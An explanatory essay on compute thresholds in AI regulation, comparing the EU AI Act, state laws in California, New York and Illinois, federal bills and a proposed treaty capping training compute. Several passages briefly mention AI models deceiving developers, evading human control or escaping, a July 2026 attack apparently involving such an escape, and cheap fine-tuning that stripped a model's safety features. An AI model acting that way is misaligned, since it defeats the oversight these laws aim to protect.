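The supply of advanced chips is extremely concentrated. In 2020, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced generations of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each item that exporters jointly control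 has between six and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Data, by contrast, comes from all over the internet, so no small group of suppliers could control it.

These properties support control over hardware more directly than they support a threshold for training runs. A reporting rule needs only a reliable count of operations, which the developer can supply. The other three properties matter when a developer lies or refuses to comply, because the authorities can then look for the data centre, question the cloud company that rents out the chips, or cut off the supply of chips. A compute cap depends on these three properties much more than a reporting rule does.

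### Six criteria for a threshold

Heim and Koessler apply six criteria to judge which measure a regulator should use to select models. Lennart Heim is also a main author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

The most important criterion is that the measure should track risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also rely on them more, which makes their failures more serious. Heim and Koessler add in a footnote that more capable models may also make fewer mistakes, and that nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

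Every link in this chain is imperfect, and the imperfections compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each correlation is 0.8 and that each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler themselves rate compute's correlation with risk as "medium", below that of capability evaluations.

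Compute does better on the practical criteria. It is a single number that developers can easily calculate, whereas tests of ability go out of date. Developers also know the number before training, because they plan a run before committing tens of millions of dollars to it, so they can have strong security in place from the first day. Outsiders can check the number, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model.

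A good measure should also be hard to manipulate. A company could train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to detect. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is harder to manipulate, because a company that uses less compute with the same methods will generally get a weaker model.

The loss in model performance discourages developers from making large cuts in training compute to avoid regulation, but does little to discourage small ones. By the corrected scaling law, cutting a run from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would increase the model's avoidable error by about half, while cutting one from 1.2 × 10^25 to just under the European threshold would increase it by only about 3%. A company near the threshold can therefore avoid the rule with almost no loss in performance. The regulator then does not oversee a model that is hardly different from those just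 above the threshold, which matters more if many companies do the same.

The last criterion is that the measure should spare small developers. Compute costs money, so a high threshold affects only companies that can also afford tests and paperwork. Belfield expected that only a few companies would be able to carry out frontier training runs, each doing so once or twice a year. But the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation available per dollar on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost as much after seven years as a run of 10^25 FLOP did at the start.

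### A first filter

Heim and Koessler's main qualification is that a threshold should only start an examination, because the strength of a rule should match the quality of the measure behind it. A crude measure such as compute can justify light, temporary duties, such as notifying the authorities and running tests. Heavier, lasting duties should depend on better evidence, such as test results. For example, a company might have to protect a large model against theft during training, but could relax the protection if tests showed the model had no dangerous abilities.

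Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide when to require a closer assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, although having that many users does not prove that a platform is harmful.

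Filtering models by training compute does not address many other problems with AI. Heim and Koessler would address discrimination in hiring through rules on how employers use AI, and copyright and privacy through rules for general-purpose models of any size. They conclude that most AI regulation should not depend on training compute.

### Selecting models before anyone knows what to test for

People who fear unprecedented harm have a particular reason to favor compute as a filter. A capability test has to target a specific ability, such as planning a cyberattack or designing a pathogen. If the worst danger comes from an ability that no model has shown before, there may be no suitable test when training begins. According to Heim and Koessler, the first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities appeared only in 2023.

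A regulator can set a compute threshold without guessing which new abilities a model will have. A threshold just above the largest training run so far covers every model trained at a scale beyond past experience. Transformer's 2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses the term "anticipated" risks for those from abilities that models lack today but may soon develop. It proposes setting a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5, testing every model that crosses it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

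The proposal depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable expectation for general-purpose language models in 2024, although the essay acknowledged that OpenAI's o1 might mark a move away from training compute as the main source of capability. The expectation is a poor guide to specialised models. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which outperformed people at predicting protein structures but was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A specialised model that could design pathogens might need just as little compute.

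Small changes after training can also remove a model's safety features. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who disabled those of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single graphics chip. The altered model answered most requests for harmful information. A compute threshold could have flagged the original model, but measuring the extra computation would not have revealed the change.

Even with a compute threshold, regulators need to know what to look for. The threshold identifies the models that deserve attention, but someone then has to choose the tests, and a dangerous model will pass if they choose the wrong ones. Heim and Koessler stress how difficult it is to prove that a model lacks an ability. The regulator does gain time from the threshold, because it knows which companies to question, can insist on security during training and can extend the tests when a new danger is discovered.

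### Missed dangerous models and harmless ones caught

Any threshold makes two kinds of mistake. It misses dangerous models that used less compute, and it catches harmless ones that used more. Moving the line reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Heim and Koessler described the choice in 2024 by dividing models into three groups:

- **Above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP):** a threshold here concentrates on models larger than any before, but may miss dangerous models below it.
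- **At the frontier (10^25 to 10^26 FLOP):** a threshold here also covers the best existing models, some of which already showed warning signs.
- **Below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25 FLOP):** a threshold here leaves a wide margin of safety, but places duties on many developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

A hypothetical example shows how to weigh missing dangerous models against testing harmless ones. Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. A high threshold selects 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones, and a low threshold selects 100, including nine. The low threshold therefore finds three more dangerous models but also subjects 77 more harmless ones to testing. If testing costs $1 million per model, the extra cost is $80 million, or about $27 million for each additional dangerous model found. That is worth paying if finding each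 one prevents $1 billion of damage.

Under a compute cap, society would lose the 77 harmless models themselves with the same move, but the cap would also stop the three dangerous ones without relying on anyone to devise the right test. Supporters of caps value that certainty, while critics emphasise the lost benefits.

The size of the feared harm affects where the threshold should be. Testing a model is worthwhile if the probability that the test prevents a disaster, multiplied by the damage avoided, exceeds the cost of the test. If a test costs $1 million and a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the break-even probability is one in ten million. If someone places a practically unlimited value on avoiding human extinction, this calculation justifies testing every model, however small, and no longer helps to choose a threshold. The practical limit is the number of competent examiners, who have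 less time for the most worrying models if they must also test thousands of others.

Transformer uses this point against critics who want to replace thresholds with direct tests for dangerous abilities. It accepts that testing every new model might catch some dangerous ones that a threshold misses, but argues that this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk, at a cost many start-ups could not bear. This is a strong argument against requiring a full set of expensive tests for every model, but a weaker one against a quick, cheap test for smaller models, which could catch some of the dangerous ones that a compute threshold misses.

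### Dangers of governing compute

Sastry and colleagues devote a large part of their paper to the harm that governing compute could do, starting with the loss of privacy. People do much of their work, shopping and socialising through computers, so monitoring computation can reveal private information. Companies' information is also at risk, because when a developer reports its training compute and security measures, competitors or foreign governments have one more place from which they could steal the details.

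They also warn about economic costs. Digital technology has grown quickly partly because people could use computers without asking permission, and even a high threshold could eventually cover much of the AI industry as training runs grow.

Sastry and colleagues are most concerned about concentration of power. A government with authority over large amounts of compute would control an increasingly important resource and could use it to suppress dissent. Powerful companies might also persuade the government to write rules that keep out their competitors. Some of the technical measures in the paper would increase these dangers. One would allow regulators to disable chips remotely, a capability that an attacker could also exploit. Another would prevent a large training run from starting until several parties had approved it. This would stop any one company from taking a grave risk alone, but it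 would also give each party a veto over technical progress. Sastry and colleagues call this idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

A rule that only requires developers to report large training runs is much less dangerous. Enforcing a prohibition is more intrusive because the authorities have to find people who are trying to hide, some of whom would also look for ways around the controls. Sastry and colleagues cite the smuggling of AI chips into China after the US restricted exports, and expect such restrictions to encourage a separate supply chain beyond American influence.

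The proposed safeguards would require governments to leave small-scale and consumer computing alone, collect as little private information as possible, review thresholds at least once a year, and allow people to challenge decisions in court. Controls that apply in advance would be limited to harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. The same reasoning led supporters to favour overseeing training. The consumer exemption would be easy to apply at first, since data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

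If dangerous models need less and less compute, regulators will have to extend monitoring to hardware that millions of people own, or accept that they cannot control some of these models. Sastry and colleagues choose to keep ordinary computers exempt. They expect many risky abilities to come within reach of computers that no government can monitor, and want society to use the large, regulated systems to develop defences before that happens.

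## How catastrophic risk is written into laws with compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds often cite the danger of human extinction, but no law that uses such a threshold makes extinction a legal test. California's legislature set the bar far lower, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, and New York and Illinois adopted the same figures. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce "systemic risks" but sets no figure for them.

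| Text | Status | Threshold (operations) | Conditions besides compute | Harm named | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Not in force since January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | No revenue test | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results |
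| EU AI Act (2024) | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | 10^25, as a presumption | No revenue test; the Commission can designate other models | "Systemic risk", with no figure | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, secure the model, report incidents |
| California SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Publish a safety framework and release reports; report incidents within 15 days |
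| New York RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, plus annual outside audits |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Before a Senate committee | 10^26 | No revenue test | Loss of control, weaponisation, scheming and other incidents, with no figure | Take part in federal testing before deployment |
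| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million for any duty, over $500 million for the heavier ones | As in California, but not limited to a single incident | Framework, release reports, incident reports, audits every six months |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) and draft bill (October 2026) | Company proposal | 10^25 | A judge must agree before the government blocks a release | At least $1 billion in damage, or about 50 deaths or serious injuries | Outside evaluation of the laboratory and its models |

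### Dangers named without a figure

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A developer could hardly tell from this description whether its next model would qualify, so the order instructed the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and applied the threshold of 10^26 operations until then.

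The lower threshold for biological models was meant to cover specialised systems that need little compute. But it would not have covered AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind trained with fewer than 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and its test results.

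The Act's recitals explain the law but impose no duties. Recital 110 covers major accidents, weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems of human control, as well as disinformation and discrimination. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity. Recital 111 calls training compute one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities and describes 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as technology changes.

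The broad European definition lets the Commission act on unlisted harms, but it also leaves companies unsure how serious a danger must be before the law requires them to act. The Code of Practice narrows the question by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

### How California counts a catastrophe

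Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The statute's definition of catastrophic risk, in the archive copy AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has three elements:

- **Likelihood:** the risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's activities must contribute materially to the harm.
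- **Size:** a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- **Cause:** the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

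All three elements must be present. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $1.2 billion from a bank in one operation, the theft would meet the tests of size and cause. Ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each would cost more in total but probably fail the single-incident test. A medical model whose bad advice killed 60 patients would probably fall outside the definition too, because bad advice is neither help with weapons nor one of the listed crimes. The statute also excludes falls in share prices, information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and lawful federal government activity.

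These figures let legislators pass a law without agreeing on whether AI could end humanity. A legislator who considers extinction a fantasy can still vote for precautions against an attack that kills 60 people. Company staff can apply the definition to concrete scenarios, and a court can count deaths and dollars but could not estimate the probability of extinction.

Most enforcement does not depend on the number of victims, however. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. In none of these cases does the attorney general have to prove that a disaster happened or was likely. The figures mainly determine which dangers the company's documents must address.

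Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, say the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies check the claims. But a company can comply with a document that contains little detail. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of xAI, whose published framework describes its precautions only in cursory terms. He sees no realistic way for California to demand more.

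### What the figures leave out

The Californian definition includes human extinction, which would exceed its 50-person threshold, but gives a company no reason to treat extinction differently from an accident with 51 victims. Suppose one model has a one in ten chance of killing 60 people and another has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is six for the first model and 8,000 for the second. Because the definition doesn't require a company to multiply probability by harm, the company could plausibly call the first risk material and dismiss the second as speculation.

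The word "foreseeable" creates a related difficulty. People who fear unprecedented harm worry most about abilities that no model has yet shown. They and their critics disagree about whether such dangers are foreseeable, and SB 53 leaves each developer to decide in its own assessment.

Some existential outcomes may also involve no single incident with 50 victims. In the broad sense of existential risk, humanity could survive but gradually lose its say in how the world is run, through thousands of lawful decisions to hand power to AI systems.

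These gaps matter less for precautions that work at every scale. Containing a model, for example, protects against both a billion-dollar cyberattack and anything worse the model might do if it escaped. The gaps matter more where a larger possible harm would justify a stronger precaution, such as delaying a training run.

The Californian rules on reporting incidents are narrower still. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count as "critical safety incidents" only if they cause death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably not qualify as loss of control, since no account of it mentions an injury. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke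 it, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to provoke an escape.

### Which developers the state laws cover

All three state laws count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. The laws cover only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biology model would probably fall outside all three laws, however much compute it used.

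California's definition of a "frontier developer" also depends on how much compute the person or company has used or intends to use. A start-up that downloads an open model trained with 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on a few chips would therefore probably not qualify. This spares small firms, but it also leaves out those who remove a model's safety features with little compute.

SB 53 then divides frontier developers by revenue. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and report on internal use. Other frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents. They also may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or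 retaliate against certain employees who report it. The law's section on civil penalties applies only to large developers, so the state has little means of making the others meet their publication and reporting duties.

A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would be in the lighter group, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford compliance staff, but a poor one to danger when investors pay for the training. The EU's AI Act would not exempt the same laboratory.

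### One model under the European and Californian rules

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and intends to sell the model in Europe. The run is the company's first above either threshold. On the fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier, it passes 10^25 operations on day 3 and 10^26 on day 29, and ends on day 58. The dates below are invented.

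| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February: the company settles its plan | It must notify the European Commission by 15 February | It has nothing to file with the state |
| 1 March: training starts | It must assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model against theft | It must have a safety framework on its website, covering the security of unreleased weights among other things |
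| 1 May: staff begin to use the finished model | The same duties continue | It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| 1 July: release | It must have evaluated the model, completed the technical documentation, informed companies that build on the model and published a summary of the training data | It must publish a transparency report by the release date, with the results of its risk assessments |
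| A serious incident | It reports to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay | It reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The European notice falls due so early because of Article 52, under which a developer must give notice within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well in advance, and the Commission's guidelines call for estimating the total before a large run begins, so notice comes before the company has performed any of the operations that the threshold counts.

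After giving notice, the company may start training without waiting for a reply. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. It must also give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. The Commission can request more information, run its own evaluation, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% would be $60 million.

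California officials, by contrast, might first learn of the run from the press. SB 53 treats the company as a frontier developer once it has started training with the intention of passing 10^26 operations, but does not require it to announce the run. The act also gives the state no power to stop training or release. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the cost of a run this size at the rental prices used earlier for 10^26 operations.

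SB 53 is more explicit than the AI Act on internal use. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so a company's own use does not trigger the transparency report. But the framework must explain how the company reviews risks before extensive internal use of a model, and how it manages the risk of the model getting around oversight during that use. These provisions address the period between training and release. The July 2026 attacks showed that a model can already harm outsiders during that period.

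If the company cut the run to 5 × 10^25 operations, every European duty in the table would still apply, but the Californian ones would no longer apply. The 1.2 × 10^25-operation model from the first worked example would also come under the European rules and none of the American state laws.

### What New York and Illinois add

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. At the prices discussed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the two tests would have covered much the same models at first. As computing got cheaper, more models above 10^26 operations would have fallen below the cost threshold and been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act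 in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the revenue test replaced the cost test.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats most of SB 53 but shortens the time for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Since the ban covers development, the company has to file before it trains a model in the state. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but includes no technical information about the training run.

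The provision works as a register despite resembling a licence, because the text gives the state no ground for refusing a complete statement. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Other violations by large developers carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements, so officials could ask for more than the statute now lists.

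Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state act of this kind to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's text, *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as the California and New York laws.

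Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate, companies must publish a framework and undergo audits starting in 2028. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

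Bullock doubts that these audits will be strict. The companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The act also gives Illinois no explicit power to write more detailed standards. The ban on tying auditors' pay to their results removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but auditors still have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again.

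### Federal proposals

Two federal proposals differ sharply on how much of the extinction argument belongs in a statute. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, includes it explicitly. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The programme's tasks would include helping Congress judge whether AI systems could "pose existential threats to humanity" and developing options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

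The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and could change itself in ways that might plausibly get around human control. Developers' duties depend on the threshold of 10^26 operations rather than on this definition, which would be very hard to apply in court.

Its definition of loss of control is much broader than that of the International AI Safety Report. A system needs to meet only one of seven conditions, which include deviating from rules set by its operators and operating beyond its intended scope. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but so would a customer-service chatbot that offered a refund against company policy. A definition this broad would be unworkable as a ground for punishment, but it is less of a problem here because it mainly determines what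 data the testing programme collects.

A developer above the threshold would have to join the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. A company would count as a covered developer as soon as it took steps to start a training run, so the government could demand material before the run ended. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry penalties of at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in the tests. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee in September 2025.

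The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, follows the state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft drops the condition that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, so ten thousand smaller frauds might count. The draft also treats loss of control or the theft of weights as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. However, only companies with revenue above $50 million would have duties as frontier developers, so a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales would be exempt.

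Unlike any of the state laws, the draft would have licensed auditors judge every six months whether a large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk after accounting for probability and magnitude. This standard requires multiplying probability by magnitude, which California's definition does not, so the result depends on the disputed risk of extinction. An auditor who put the probability of extinction at one in a thousand could hardly approve any model, while one who put it at zero would consider only disasters short of extinction.

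In return for these duties, the draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The California, New York and Illinois acts would be the most at risk of suspension. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, mainly because the Commerce Department could write and enforce detailed standards. He still opposes it as written because courts might read the suspension to cover other state laws. He also notes that it is unclear what a company would have to do if an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

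Anthropic's proposals would give the catastrophe figures a stronger role. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June 2026, sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, whose effect on start-ups is disputed. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill based on the framework, which Politico later obtained. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine laboratories and their models, and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report a catastrophic danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model's release.

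Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure about 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The state laws use these figures to define what a company must write about, but under the bill a judge would have to decide whether a particular model could cause that much harm, based on test results and expert forecasts about something that had not happened. That is far harder for a court to decide than whether a company published a document on time.

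TechSpot mocks the cut-off because a model that threatened 49 people would pass. Any numerical limit has this problem, but it matters more when the limit determines whether a product may be sold. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has an evident interest in that clause, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force it to withdraw a model without a hearing. Under the draft, the department would have had to persuade a judge first.

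### Changing the thresholds

Training methods and the cost of compute change quickly, so each of these texts needs some way to revise its threshold. The EU's procedure is the fastest on paper. Under Article 51, the Commission can amend the threshold or add benchmarks and other indicators by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can also designate individual models, which lets it cover a dangerous model that was trained with little compute.

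California's procedure is slower. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the legal test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler preferred compute to other measures on similar practical grounds, so a replacement based on capability tests would start at a disadvantage.

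New York's office must report annually from 2028 and include any changes to the law it recommends, and the Illinois senate's version requires similar reports from 2029. The Great American AI Act would require yearly recommendations from 2028, and its transparency rules would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. That would protect developers from sudden changes by officials, but it would also make an outdated threshold about as hard to correct as any other statute.

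As of December 2026, none of these procedures is known to have changed a threshold. The main change to the rules on coverage came through ordinary legislation, when New York replaced its cost test with a revenue test before its law took effect. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still listed which companies SB 53 should cover among the choices California had to make.

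## Proposals to cap or slow training

None of these laws forbids a company to train a model because of its size, but some people who fear human extinction want governments to impose such a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system, and for governments to lower that ceiling as training methods improved. Neither text gave a specific limit in number of operations.

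### A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 operations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of a ceiling into treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, and they start from the argument of his book with Nate Soares. They define artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their agreement would keep anyone from building it until researchers knew how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

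The draft sorts training runs into three bands. The third column uses the earlier example of 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and the last column uses the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Size of run | Rule | Time to reach the upper limit on 10,000 chips | Size of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | 42 minutes | Up to 9 billion parameters |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 2.9 days | 9 to 91 billion parameters |
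| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | – | Over 91 billion parameters |

In the middle band, a government would have to report each run in its territory to a new Coalition Technical Body before training began, and give the body's staff access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The body could examine copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

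The draft would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and the public has already downloaded the weights of many of them. The draft would therefore restrict only further training of these models, limiting it to 10^23 operations. The body could also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

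An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the body, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The limits on training depend on rules about hardware. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the body. At peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At 40% utilisation, they would take 18 days and five years. Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore enter the middle band within weeks but would need years to break the ban.

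According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors must verify that no monitored facility is doing forbidden training, that every new AI chip goes to a monitored facility, and that nobody has a hidden stock of older chips large enough for a violation. Lowering the cap makes the last condition harder to verify, because a smaller hidden stock is then enough to exceed it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is safer than one of 10^26 if countries obey it, but it is much harder to verify.

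If a country broke the rules or refused to join, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

### Reasons for a cap below existing models

Scher and colleagues put the ceiling a little below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. In a post explaining the ceiling on the forum LessWrong, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they use compute as a stand-in for capability, as Heim and Koessler do, because developers know before training how much compute they will use.

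Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could replace human AI researchers. Scaling laws do not help much, because they predict average error rather than abilities and hold only while methods and data stay the same. The post compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

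The choice of a cap depends on where someone thinks the dangerous level of training compute might lie, as well as on how uncertain they are. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to lie in each of the six powers of ten between 10^25 and 10^31. Raising a cap from 10^25 to 10^26 then adds a one in six chance of disaster, which almost nobody would accept. For someone who spreads the same uncertainty between 10^30 and 10^36, the same change adds no danger. The argument for slowing training now therefore also requires believing that the dangerous level may well be close.

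The institute's researchers point out that AI companies have begun to say they cannot rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological weapons, and that AI may already be speeding up research inside those companies. But they also say that current frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, which makes a ceiling of 10^24 operations, below what those models used, look needlessly strict. They set it that low partly because they assume the agreement would take effect after one or two years. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would by then produce what takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 today. The rest of the gap between the ceiling and current models allows for secret research and for what the researchers don't know. Even so, they call the ceiling a gamble that 10^24 operations will not be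 enough to train a dangerous model.

A commenter on the post thought the gamble could fail badly because 10^20 operations might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 can perform that many in about a day, and no government could enforce a limit that low. Uncertainty about how much computing superintelligence needs makes a high cap look reckless, but it also makes it impossible to show that a low cap is safe.

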